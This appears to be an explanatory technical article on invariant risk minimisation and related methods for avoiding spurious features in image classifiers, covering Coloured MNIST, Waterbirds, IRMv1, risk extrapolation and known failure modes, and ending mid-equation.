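# Invariant risk minimisation and learning causal features from paired images

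## Why image classifiers rely on features that do not define the class

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a class such as "cow" or "camel". Developers train the network without specifying what a cow looks like, by adjusting its weights until its answers match the labels on a set of pictures. It can therefore learn to rely on anything in the pictures that helps it match the labels. Most photographs of cows show pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) present a thought experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* in which a network classifies such photographs well by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. The network then misclassifies an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

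The cow example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which tested a commercial image tagger on pictures of cows. The tagger labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow", and for another beach picture the closest label was "mammal".

The main experiment in "Recognition in Terra Incognita" trained a classifier on pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by passing animals, at ten locations in the American Southwest. The classifier got 19.06% of animals wrong on other days at the same locations and 41.04% wrong at nine new locations, although the overall mix of species was similar. Cropping each picture to a box around the animal lowered these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. So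 scenery is probably not the whole explanation. Lighting and camera type also differ between locations.

### Training on the average loss

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Take n training images x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, and a loss ℓ that grows as a prediction gets worse. ERM looks for the classifier f with the smallest average loss:

R(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

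The training program computes this loss on a small batch of images, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The formula contains only pixels and labels. It has no term that separates the outline of a cow from the grass under it, so if responding to grass lowers the loss, training strengthens that response. Grass is real evidence of a cow in new pictures from the same source, but relying on it can cause errors in pictures from other sources.

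The network often relies more on the grass than on the animal's shape, and Arjovsky and colleagues suggest why. A modern network can have as many weights as training examples, or more, so many different settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Standard training tends towards the simpler settings, and a large patch of green is simpler to detect than a cow. Once detecting green is enough to classify nearly every picture correctly, only the few exceptions push the weights towards detecting shape.

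A *nuisance feature* is a property of the input, such as background or colour, that should not affect the predicted class. Some papers call it a "spurious" or "style" feature. A *causal feature* ("core" or "invariant" in some papers) keeps the same relation to the class when nuisance features change. A *spurious correlation* is an association between a nuisance feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere.

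An *environment* is a set of conditions for collecting data, with its own distribution of inputs and labels. In the cow example of Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one country might stand in green pasture and 90% in another. The link between "cow" and "green" is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that the link is spurious. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) loses this information because it pools and shuffles the pictures from both countries. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) starts by keeping the two sets separate.

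### Causes, effects and interventions

Most of this literature uses a structural causal model to make the phrases "should not affect" and "can break elsewhere" precise. The model has one equation for each variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and random noise. It can be drawn as a set of points with arrows from causes to effects. An intervention replaces one or more equations and leaves the others unchanged.

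Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, give a model that suits photographs. In a simplified version of their diagram, arrows run from the class, say "cow", to the causal features, such as the shape of the head, and to the nuisance features, such as grass and light. Both kinds of feature have an arrow to the image. A final arrow represents an outside intervention, which acts only on the nuisance features. For example, if the cow is moved from a field to a beach, sand replaces the grass but the head keeps its shape, so a classifier that used only the head would give the same answer. Deciding which features are causal is partly a matter of judgement, as Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen concede when they ask whether grey is an integral part of an elephant.

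The direction of the arrows at the top of the diagram is also debatable. The diagram is right when a photographer sets out to take a picture of a cow, because the class comes before the image. When a person labels an existing picture, the image is a cause of the label. The working definition of a causal feature applies in both cases, because it requires only that the feature's relation to the class hold when nuisance features change.

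A model with three variables, also from Arjovsky and colleagues, puts numbers on the temptation:

- X₁ ← noise with variance σ²
- Y ← X₁ + noise with variance σ²
- X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from its cause, X₁, and its effect, X₂. The least-squares prediction from both is X₁/(σ² + 1) + σ²X₂/(σ² + 1), so the effect gets a weight of 0.91 in an environment with σ² = 10 and 0.95 in one with σ² = 20. ERM favours this prediction because it has a lower training error. At σ² = 10, its mean squared error is 0.91, compared with 10 for a prediction from the cause alone. But if an intervention fixes X₂ at one million, Y does not change, while the prediction jumps to more than 900,000. The rule "predict X₁" has a higher error on the training data, but that error stays the same whatever happens to X₂.

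### Coloured MNIST

The standard image example of this problem is Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues made in three steps from MNIST, a widely used collection of greyscale handwritten digits.

1. Give each image a provisional label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one the classifier has to predict.
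3. Start from green for a final label of 0 and red for a final label of 1, then swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in one training environment, 0.1 in the other, and 0.9 in the test environment.

In training, colour predicts the label better than the digit does, because colour depends on the final label rather than on the digit. It agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, so a classifier that uses only colour scores about 85% across the two. In the test environment, the same classifier scores 10%. A classifier that identifies every digit correctly and ignores colour scores 75% in every environment, because a quarter of the labels are wrong for the digit shown.

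Using both features does not rescue the shape. Suppose the two disagree about an image. In the pooled training data the colour is right and the shape wrong with probability 0.85 × 0.25, or about 0.21, while the reverse has probability 0.15 × 0.75, or about 0.11. The colour is the better bet in every such case, so the most accurate rule for the training distribution follows it and disregards the shape. (Shape still carries information about how confident to be.)

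A network trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) scored 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test environment. The training score is above the 85% that colour alone would give, which suggests that the network also memorised some individual images. The same kind of network, given the images in grey, scored 73.5% on the training environments and 73.0% on the test environment.

The 17.1% accuracy is far below chance because the test environment reverses the link between colour and label. Had the colours been random, a classifier that relies on colour would have scored about 50%. The 25% label noise also makes the causal feature artificially less predictive. In most photographs the animal determines the class almost completely, and one could hope that ERM would then learn to use it.

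### Photographs, and accuracy by group

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tests classifiers on a dataset called Waterbirds, made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each class appears equally often on both backgrounds.

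Average accuracy doesn't show how well a model classifies images like those 56, so researchers use *worst-group accuracy*. Each combination of class and nuisance value forms a group, giving four groups here, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among them. An ERM network on Waterbirds had an average accuracy of 97.3%, with the groups weighted as in the training data, but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

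The network reached 100% training accuracy in every group, apparently by memorising the rare images without learning from them what a waterbird looks like. When Sagawa and colleagues penalised large weights heavily enough to prevent a perfect fit, average accuracy stayed at 95.7% while accuracy on the worst group fell to 21.3%. A group of 56 images out of 4,795 contributes little more than 1% of the average loss, so ERM can fit it poorly with little effect on that average.

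Worst-group accuracy is still a standard measure. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports it alongside average accuracy and includes a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. Because the original has labelling errors, small differences in accuracy on it are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. According to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018), it contains 202,599 images of 10,177 people, each image labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes. In the usual test, the class is hair colour, blond or dark, and the nuisance feature is gender. The two are naturally correlated in the dataset because blond men are rare, appearing in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Sagawa and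 colleagues found that empirical risk minimisation (ERM) had an accuracy of 94.8% on average and 41.1% in the worst group. *Invariance Pair-Guided Learning* (Surner, Khelil and Bothmann, 2025) later reported 94.9% and 47.8% for the same method.

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presents PACS, a dataset of 9,991 images in seven categories, including dogs, guitars and houses. The images come from four environments (photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches), and the classifier trains on some of these and is tested on one it has never seen. This problem does not involve a rare group, because the nuisance feature is the whole style of depiction, which takes a new value at test time.

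### A nuisance feature that nobody would have listed

A feature that does not define the class can be much harder to see than a lake behind a bird. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained a five-layer network on CelebA photographs to detect whether a person wears glasses, after lowering the JPEG quality of only the pictures with glasses. People barely notice this change. The network made no errors on its training images and had an error rate of 2% on new pictures prepared in the same way.

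Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen then reversed the treatment, so that the pictures without glasses had the lower quality, and the error rate rose to 65%, compared with 50% for random guessing. As with Coloured MNIST, the reversal accounts for part of this error, and a test with quality unrelated to glasses would presumably have produced a lower rate. Still, the network relied largely on traces of compression, even though glasses are easy to see in the middle of a face. Worst-group accuracy would not have helped a developer who had not thought of compression, because someone has to name the nuisance feature before the groups can be formed. Their proposed method, which penalises differences in predictions between pictures of the same person, does not require naming the feature.

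Larger models still have this problem. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes background correlations as a particular source of error in the image encoders of vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text. It raises the practical concern that a medical imaging model may link a disease to a particular scanner. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) names correlations between objects and their usual backgrounds as one important reason why models that answer questions about images report objects that are not in the picture. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, still describe catastrophic failure in ordinary classifiers when the background is misleading.

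### When the training data contain no exceptions

The Waterbirds training set includes 56 waterbirds on land. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used a version, usually called Waterbird-100, in which every training waterbird is on water and every training landbird is on land, while the test set stays balanced. In experiments by Surner and colleagues, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 37.2% on Waterbird-100.

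It is hard to call this an error by the network, because the labels "waterbird or landbird" and "water or land" now match on every training picture, and a classifier for either task can fit them perfectly. Petryk and colleagues showed this by keeping the training set, changing the validation and test labels from bird to background, and training an ordinary network. As a background classifier, it averaged 86.75% accuracy over the four groups and 72.90% in the worst group.

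Information about which task the developer intended has to come from outside the labelled set, because neither more images of the same kind nor a better optimiser would provide it. Petryk and colleagues used phrases such as "a photo of a bird" to direct the network towards the relevant part of the image. An invariant pair, such as two images of the same bird against different backgrounds, can also provide this information.

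## How invariant risk minimisation works

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for relations that stay the same in every environment, instead of pooling the data as empirical risk minimisation (ERM) does. Nobody therefore has to list grass as a nuisance feature beforehand. Statisticians had already used this kind of stability to look for causes in tables of measured variables, and IRM adapts their idea to inputs such as images.

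### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, use data from several environments to find which of a set of candidate variables are direct causes of a target Y. They assume that some set of these variables, S*, predicts Y by the same linear formula in every environment, with errors that have the same distribution everywhere and are independent of the variables in S*. The direct causes of Y form such a set, provided that whatever distinguishes the environments does not affect Y directly.

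Their method, invariant causal prediction, has a simple version with three steps:

1. For every subset of the candidates, including the empty one, fit a regression of Y on that subset to the pooled data.
2. Compare the regression's errors in each environment with its errors in the others. Reject the subset if the mean or the variance differs by more than chance would explain.
3. Report the variables that belong to every surviving subset.

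Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data on yeast genes, some of it from experiments that disabled other genes. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in those experiments than in ordinary cells, so the test rejects the empty subset. When the regression includes the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference is no longer significant, so the test does not reject that subset.

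If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the final list is free of false causes with at least 95% probability. This is because S*, the set of true causes, passes its own test with at least that probability, and when it does, the variables common to all passing subsets must lie inside S*. The guarantee makes the method conservative. With a single environment, there is nothing to compare, so the empty subset passes and the list is empty.

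None of this carries over to pixels. The method needs variables that mean the same thing in every example, but the pixel at the centre of a photograph may show a cow's flank in one picture and grass in the next. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that causation holds between the things in front of the camera, and that pixels only record them. There are also far too many subsets to test, since an MNIST digit has 784 pixels and therefore about 10²³⁶ subsets.

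### The IRM objective

IRM lets the network construct its own variables. It splits the classifier into a representation Φ, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into a prediction. (In a deep network one can think of w as the last layer and Φ as everything before it.) Write Rᵉ for the risk in environment e, meaning the average loss there. The problem is then:

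minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

The first line minimises the total loss, much as ERM does, but the constraint is new. Suppose a developer freezes Φ and trains a separate classifier on top of it for each environment. Φ satisfies the constraint if a single classifier is the best choice in every environment. This is a bi-level optimisation because the constraint contains its own minimisation problems, one per environment.

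For the usual losses, squared error and cross-entropy, the best classifier predicts the average label among inputs that share the same features. The constraint therefore requires that inputs with the same value of Φ have the same average label in every environment. In Coloured MNIST, a representation that encodes only colour violates the constraint, because colour agrees with the label more often in one training environment than in the other (90% against 80%). A representation that encodes only whether the digit is low or high satisfies it, because this agrees with the label equally often in both.

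A representation that discards all information about the input also satisfies the constraint if the average label is the same in every environment. The first line of the problem rules this representation out whenever a more informative one satisfies the constraint too.

### The linear example

The three-variable model of Arjovsky and colleagues is small enough to solve by hand. Write s for its changing variance σ², so that X₁ has variance s, Y adds noise of variance s to X₁, and X₂ adds noise of variance 1 to Y. Take two training environments, s = 1 and s = 4. Least-squares regression then gives:

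| Variables kept | Coefficients at s = 1 | Coefficients at s = 4 | Mean squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 2 and 8 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 and 4 |
| X₂ | 2/3 | 8/9 | 0.67 and 0.89 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/5 and 4/5 | 0.50 and 0.80 |

X₂ always differs from Y by an error of variance 1, while X₁ differs from Y by an error of variance s. As s grows, a regression on both variables gives more weight to X₂. ERM would keep both variables, because together they give the smallest errors. IRM excludes using both, and also X₂ alone, because neither option has coefficients that are best in both environments. Only X₁ and the empty representation are left in the table. X₁ has a total error of 5, compared with 10 for the empty representation, so IRM selects X₁ with a coefficient of 1.

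Invariant causal prediction would fail here because the errors of the regression on X₁ have variance 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, so with enough data the test rejects the true cause. IRM allows this change because it compares only the best prediction rules, not the noise around them.

### From the ideal problem to IRMv1

Solving the bi-level problem exactly is impractical for a neural network. Any change to Φ can change the best classifier in each environment, so every training step would require several complete training runs. Arjovsky and colleagues derive IRMv1, a version that needs less computation, as follows.

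The first step is to replace the constraint with a penalty. The program then minimises the sum over environments of Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e), where D measures how far w is from being optimal in environment e and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The next choice is D. An obvious candidate is the squared distance between w and the environment's own best classifier, but it behaves badly exactly where it matters. Let the representation in the linear example be (X₁, cX₂), with w = (1, 0), so that c = 0 is the desired answer. At s = 1 the best coefficients are 1/2 and 1/(2c). As c shrinks, the second coefficient grows to compensate, reaching 50 at c = 0.01, and the penalty explodes just before the point where it should vanish. Arjovsky and colleagues instead measure how badly w violates the normal equations, the linear equations that a least-squares solution satisfies:

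D(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[ΦᵀΦ]w − E[ΦᵀY]‖²

In the example this equals (cs)², which falls smoothly to zero with c.

This penalty can be evaded, because dividing all the features by 1,000 and multiplying w by 1,000 makes D almost zero without changing any prediction. Holding w constant and training only Φ prevents this. In principle, the restriction does not rule out any predictors, because Φ can perform any invertible transformation that w might have performed.

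The last step is to fix w at the single number 1. For linear predictors and convex losses, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a vector of coefficients v is an invariant predictor exactly when v·∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 in every environment. That product is the slope of the risk as one scales all the predictions up or down together. A scalar classifier is therefore enough to check for invariance, and Φ can output the prediction itself. Written for a general loss, the result is IRMv1:

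minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken with respect to w at w = 1.

In practice, the program multiplies the network's outputs by a dummy number w, fixed at 1, and computes the slope of each environment's loss with respect to w. A positive slope means that scaling the outputs down slightly would lower that environment's loss, and a negative slope means that scaling them up slightly would. The penalty is zero only when every slope is zero. With λ = 0, the method reduces to ERM with equal weight on each environment.

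For a rule aX₁ + bX₂ in the linear example, the slope is

2 · { s·[(a + b)(a + b − 1) + b(b − 1)] + b² }.

If this is zero at both s = 1 and s = 4, then b² and the square bracket must both be zero, so b = 0 and a is either 0 or 1. The invariant rules are therefore "always predict 0" and "predict X₁", and the second has the lower risk. Two environments are enough here, even though the representation may mix the variables in any proportion.

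ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives 2X₁/7 + 5X₂/7. Its slopes are +0.61 at s = 1 and −0.61 at s = 4. ERM selects this rule because the slopes cancel in the pooled data, but the IRMv1 penalty adds their squares, which do not cancel. The IRMv1 objective for this rule is about 1.43 + 0.75λ, compared with 5 for "predict X₁" at any λ, so the causal rule has the lower objective once λ exceeds about 4.8. The true minimum is a compromise between the two rules and approaches the causal rule slowly as λ grows. At λ = 1,000 it still gives X₂ a weight of about 0.1.

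IRMv1 has weaknesses that the ideal problem does not. Its objective is non-convex, and a predictor that always outputs 0 satisfies the gradient condition in every environment, so the result can depend on where training starts. Rescaling the output is also only one way to improve a classifier, so when the relation between the output and the label is nonlinear, the gradient can be zero in every environment even though the predictor is not invariant.

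Training estimates the slope from small batches, so the estimate is noisy, and squaring it gives too large a value on average. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the slopes from two separate batches, which gives the right value on average.

Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, avoid the gradient penalty. They give each environment its own classifier on top of Φ and make predictions with the average of these classifiers. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the risk in its own environment, until no change to a single classifier would lower that risk further (a Nash equilibrium). The average is then optimal in every environment, because changing any one classifier could have turned the average into any other allowed classifier. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the predictors at these equilibria are exactly IRM's invariant predictors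 if the class of allowed classifiers is closed under addition and scaling. In their experiments, accuracy was similar to or better than that of IRMv1 and varied much less between runs.

### The original experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on larger versions of the linear example. The cause and the effect each had ten dimensions, and each of the three training environments had 1,000 samples. Some versions added a hidden variable that influenced all the others, and some gave the program only a scrambled mixture of the variables. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight set-ups. Invariant causal prediction usually rejected most of the true causes, as expected of a conservative method.

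Coloured MNIST was the test on images. These were the 2019 results, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

The IRM network lost almost 17 points of training accuracy but gained almost 50 in the test environment. It still relied partly on colour, and scored six points lower in the test environment than the greyscale network. Arjovsky and colleagues also found that its predictions were not fully invariant, especially the most confident ones. They suspected that too few images received such extreme scores for the program to estimate the differences between environments at those scores.

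The size of λ matters a great deal in this task. A classifier that follows colour with 85% confidence is overconfident in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time and underconfident in the other. But the slopes are only +0.087 and −0.087, and their squares sum to 0.015. Its total cross-entropy loss is 0.85, against 1.12 for a classifier that follows the digit with 75% confidence. The penalty outweighs this difference only when λ is above about 19.

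Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) describe how they chose λ for the linear data but not for Coloured MNIST. Krueger and colleagues (2020) give the most likely account in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*. They reused the same settings, refer to an earlier random search by Arjovsky and colleagues, and mark results in their own Coloured MNIST comparison as tuned on the test set. That would make the 66.9% an oracle result, meaning it relied on data a developer would not normally have. It shows that IRMv1 can find the digit rule, but not that a developer could have found the right settings without seeing reversed colours. When Krueger and colleagues compared methods on the DomainBed test suite using in-domain validation, IRM scored 51.8% on Coloured MNIST and ERM scored 52.0%.

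The timing of the penalty also matters. Krueger and colleagues got the best results by training normally for about 100 passes through the data and then sharply raising the penalty. If the penalty is strong from the start, it pushes the network towards a constant prediction before the network has learned any useful features. If it rises too late, the network has already memorised the training images, so the losses and their slopes are all close to zero. Ordinary ERM, run for long enough on Coloured MNIST, drove the IRMv1 penalty down even though it was not trained to do so. The best time to raise the penalty was when memorisation began, which a developer can detect from the training environments alone. However, Krueger and colleagues developed this guideline on Coloured MNIST and had not yet tested it on another task.

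### Risk extrapolation

Krueger and colleagues proposed a simpler requirement: the risk itself should be equal across the training environments. Their main method, V-REx, minimises

Σₑ Rᵉ + β · Var(R¹, …, Rᵐ),

where m is the number of environments and β sets the weight of the variance. The program may have to make the easiest environment worse in order to equalise the risks.

The name "risk extrapolation" comes from how the method combines the training environments. A mixture of two environments has a risk between their two risks, so protecting against all mixtures protects only against conditions within the training range. Krueger and colleagues also allow negative weights, which extend the range beyond the training data. In Coloured MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first training environment and 90% in the second, and weights of 8 and −7 give exactly the test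 rate of 10% (8 × 80% − 7 × 90%). Nothing else differs between the environments, so any classifier's test risk is, apart from sampling error, eight times its risk in the first training environment minus seven times its risk in the second. If the two training risks are equal, the test risk equals them too. With the settings from the IRM experiment, V-REx scored 68.7% in the test environment, which is within the run-to-run variation of IRM's 66.9%.

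Equal risks and equal best classifiers are different demands, however, and the linear example separates them sharply. The risk of the rule aX₁ + bX₂ is

s·[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²] + b².

The risk is the same at s = 1 and s = 4 only if the square bracket is zero, which means a = 0 and b = 1. Risk extrapolation therefore selects X₂, the effect, as its predictor, with a risk of 1 in both environments, whereas IRM selects the cause. If the noise in X₂ varied between environments and the noise in Y stayed fixed, both methods would select the cause.

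Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their requirement of equal risk penalises a correct rule when some environments are inherently noisier than others. In one of the larger linear tasks with varying noise in Y, the mean squared error of the weights on the nuisance variables was about 19 for their method and 0.1 for IRM.

V-REx has the advantage over IRM under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes between environments but the relation between input and label does not, so IRM has nothing to correct. Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Coloured MNIST that added a shift in the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour, and tried 340 random settings on each. In the variants with strong shifts, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx beat chance with 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of the settings. V-REx could therefore succeed, but only if the user knew which settings to choose.

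A theorem for the linear case assumes that all the causes of Y are among the inputs, that the environments arise from interventions on the inputs only, and that the noise in Y is constant. If the data include interventions that set each input to three different fixed values, then a predictor with equal squared error across all of them must use the causal coefficients. If a coefficient is wrong, the risk is a quadratic function of the value at which that input is set. A quadratic takes any given value at most twice, so the risk cannot be equal at all three values. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) nevertheless considered the theoretical basis of V-REx inadequate. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, they proposed a slightly different variance penalty with its own theory and a rule for tuning its weight.

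### When IRM provably works in new environments

Satisfying the IRM constraint in the training environments is useful only if the predictor also satisfies it in new environments. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that this happens for linear data under certain conditions. Suppose Y depends on d causal features plus independent noise, and the program receives a linear mixture of these features and some nuisance features. If a representation of rank r (one that keeps r independent directions) satisfies the constraint in more than d − r + d/r training environments, and those environments differ enough from one another, then the predictor is invariant in all environments of the same kind.

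With ten causal features, the theorem requires 20 environments at rank 1 and only two at rank 10. The environments have to differ in substance, so randomly splitting one dataset would not help. Arjovsky and colleagues tried to extend the theorem to nonlinear representations but could not.

Toyota and Fukumizu (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved a nonlinear result. They divide the input into a causal part and a remainder, and count as an environment any distribution in which the causal part has the same fixed relation to the label. The remainder can behave in any way at all. Their theorem states that a solution of the bi-level problem has the lowest possible worst-case risk over all these environments, under the following conditions:

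- Every representation that is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all environments.
- The training environments together cover every value of the causal part.
- The representation has at least as many dimensions as the causal part.
- For squared error, the probability density of the label varies continuously with the causal part. For cross-entropy, at least two labels are possible at every value of the causal part.

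The representation and the classifier may be any continuous functions, which is a reasonable idealisation of large neural networks. Toyota and Fukumizu also use a stricter definition of invariance, which requires the whole distribution of labels given the features to match, not only the best classifier.

The first condition is the hardest to meet. It requires training environments varied enough to expose every nuisance feature, and when Toyota and Fukumizu wrote, nobody had found a general way to guarantee this in the nonlinear setting. The second condition is demanding for photographs because the training set would have to cover every possible appearance of the animal. The condition for cross-entropy holds in Coloured MNIST because of its random label noise, but fails for pictures in which the animal fully determines the label. These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so IRM may still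 work where one of them fails. The theorem also concerns only exact solutions of the bi-level problem and does not guarantee that IRMv1 finds one.

### The case for invariance in 2026

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, returns to the idea behind IRM, which he had developed with Arjovsky and colleagues seven years earlier. He condenses it into a rule: "Frame your question so its answer matches across situations." In symbols, for cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers, the constraint becomes

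Y ⊥ E | Φ(X),

where E is the environment. Once the features Φ(X) are known, learning which environment an image came from should add nothing to the prediction of its label.

Lopez-Paz's main argument is philosophical and concerns maximum likelihood, the principle of fitting a model to make the training data as probable as possible. If a training corpus repeats "The capital of France is Berlin" often enough, the sentence becomes probable even though it is false. People believe that the capital is Paris because independent sources agree on it. Lopez-Paz draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that an objective fact stays the same under all admissible transformations. In IRM, the training environments correspond to these transformations. Choosing them is as hard in IRM as in Nozick's account, because neither provides a way to determine in advance which ones are admissible.

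Lopez-Paz concedes that the evidence for IRM over ERM was limited. He attributes this to the difficulty of the bi-level optimisation problem and to class labels, which carry only a few bits of information each. For example, the label "waterbird" does not show whether the classifier relied on the bird or the water. A language model's written reasoning might mention the water, if that reasoning reflects what the model used.

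Lopez-Paz therefore proposes applying invariance to language models when they answer questions. The model would list perspectives that might change the answer, respond from each of them, and then extract what the responses have in common. For a set of medical symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. The proposal is a sketch without experiments. Its main limit, he notes, is that the perspectives all come from one model, so comparing them cannot expose an error that runs through the model's whole training corpus. Catching such errors would require other models, retrieved documents or experiments in the world.

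## When invariant risk minimisation fails, and the proposed repairs

The weak results that Lopez-Paz concedes come partly from the ideal problem of invariant risk minimisation (IRM), partly from IRMv1, its practical version with a gradient penalty, and partly from how researchers choose the settings. Distinguishing these causes is useful because a better penalty cannot help where the ideal problem already has the wrong solution.

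### More nuisance features than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM in a simple classification model. The label y is +1 or −1, and each feature equals y times some mean, plus Gaussian noise. The means and noise levels of the causal features are the same in every environment, while those of the nuisance features vary. The classifier receives a mixture of all the features and has unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective, not a shortage of examples.

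When the mixture is linear, IRM needs more training environments than nuisance features. With that many, every useful linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint excludes the nuisance features, apart from degenerate cases. With the same number or fewer, some representation that uses the nuisance features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the best causal predictor, so IRM selects it.

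An example with two countries and two nuisance features, grass and sunshine, shows how this happens. Every feature has noise of variance 1, and the means of grass and sunshine are (2, 1) in the first country and (1, 2) in the second. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum does, because it has mean 3 and variance 2 in both countries. There is also one causal feature, with mean 1. A classifier that uses only the causal feature is right 84% of the time, and one that also uses the sum is right 99% of the time. Both satisfy the constraint, so IRM selects the more accurate one. In a third country with means (−2, −1), that classifier is right only 7% of the time. If this country had been in the training data, no combination of grass and sunshine would have satisfied the constraint.

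A classifier using only the sum, and no causal feature, would be right 98% of the time in the two training countries. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that solutions that use only nuisance features exist more generally, if those features are informative enough. They also extend their results to several alternatives to IRM, including risk extrapolation.

How damaging this is depends on the number of nuisance features. Photographs have a great many, and few datasets come with a matching number of environments. Coloured MNIST has only one, and two environments are enough. (Pair-based methods face a similar count, of pairs instead of environments.)

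### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

With a non-linear representation, even a large number of environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that passes for invariant in training and behaves like empirical risk minimisation (ERM) elsewhere:

1. For each training environment and class, draw a ball around the mean of the nuisance features, large enough to contain almost all the examples.
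2. If an input falls inside a ball, output only its causal features.
3. If it falls outside every ball, output all its features, including the nuisance features.
4. Put on top the classifier that ERM would have learned from all the features.

With 100 nuisance features, each with noise of variance 1, a typical example lies about 10 from its mean, and fewer than 4 in a million lie more than 14.1 away. Balls of radius 14.1 around the means therefore contain nearly all the training examples, so the predictor is almost always identical to the best causal predictor on the training data. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of the fraction of examples outside the balls, so it is practically zero. In a new environment far from all the balls, however, the predictor behaves like ERM on nearly all examples. If the nuisance features there also point strongly enough towards the wrong class, its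 error rate is above 97%.

This proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training a neural network would find it, and the construction is an odd one for a network to learn. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where each one lies.

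Rosenfeld and colleagues accept that IRM can work if the training environments cover the space of possible environments, but add that ERM should then work just as well. Coloured MNIST seems to be a middle case. Both colours appear with both labels in training, so no test image falls outside the training range, yet ERM still fails when the correlation between colour and label reverses, and IRM can succeed. The objection is stronger for photographs, where a new background may be unlike anything in the training set. Toyota and Fukumizu's guarantee for non-linear IRM avoids the problem by assuming that every representation that is invariant in training is invariant everywhere.

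### How IRMv1 can favour colour

Kamath and colleagues found a different fault, in IRMv1 rather than in the ideal problem. They reduced Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. Each bit equals the label, +1 or −1, unless randomly flipped. The digit bit is flipped with the same probability in every environment, while the colour bit is flipped with a probability β that varies between environments.

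With the original numbers (the digit indicates the wrong label 25% of the time, β = 0.1 and 0.2), IRMv1 with an unlimited penalty finds the same predictor as ideal IRM. This predictor ignores colour and outputs 0.5 with the sign indicated by the digit. Its loss, half the squared error, is 0.375 in every environment. When β rises to 0.9, ERM has a loss of 0.985, worse than the 0.5 from always answering 0.

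Now make the digit more reliable, wrong only 10% of the time, and train with β = 0.2 and 0.25. Write a for the size of the output when digit and colour agree, and b for the output in the digit's direction when they disagree. A predictor that ignores colour has a = b. IRMv1 requires the slope of the loss to be zero as the outputs are scaled up or down, which gives

(0.9a² + 0.1b² − 0.9a + 0.1b) + β · (a − b)(1 − 0.8(a + b)) = 0.

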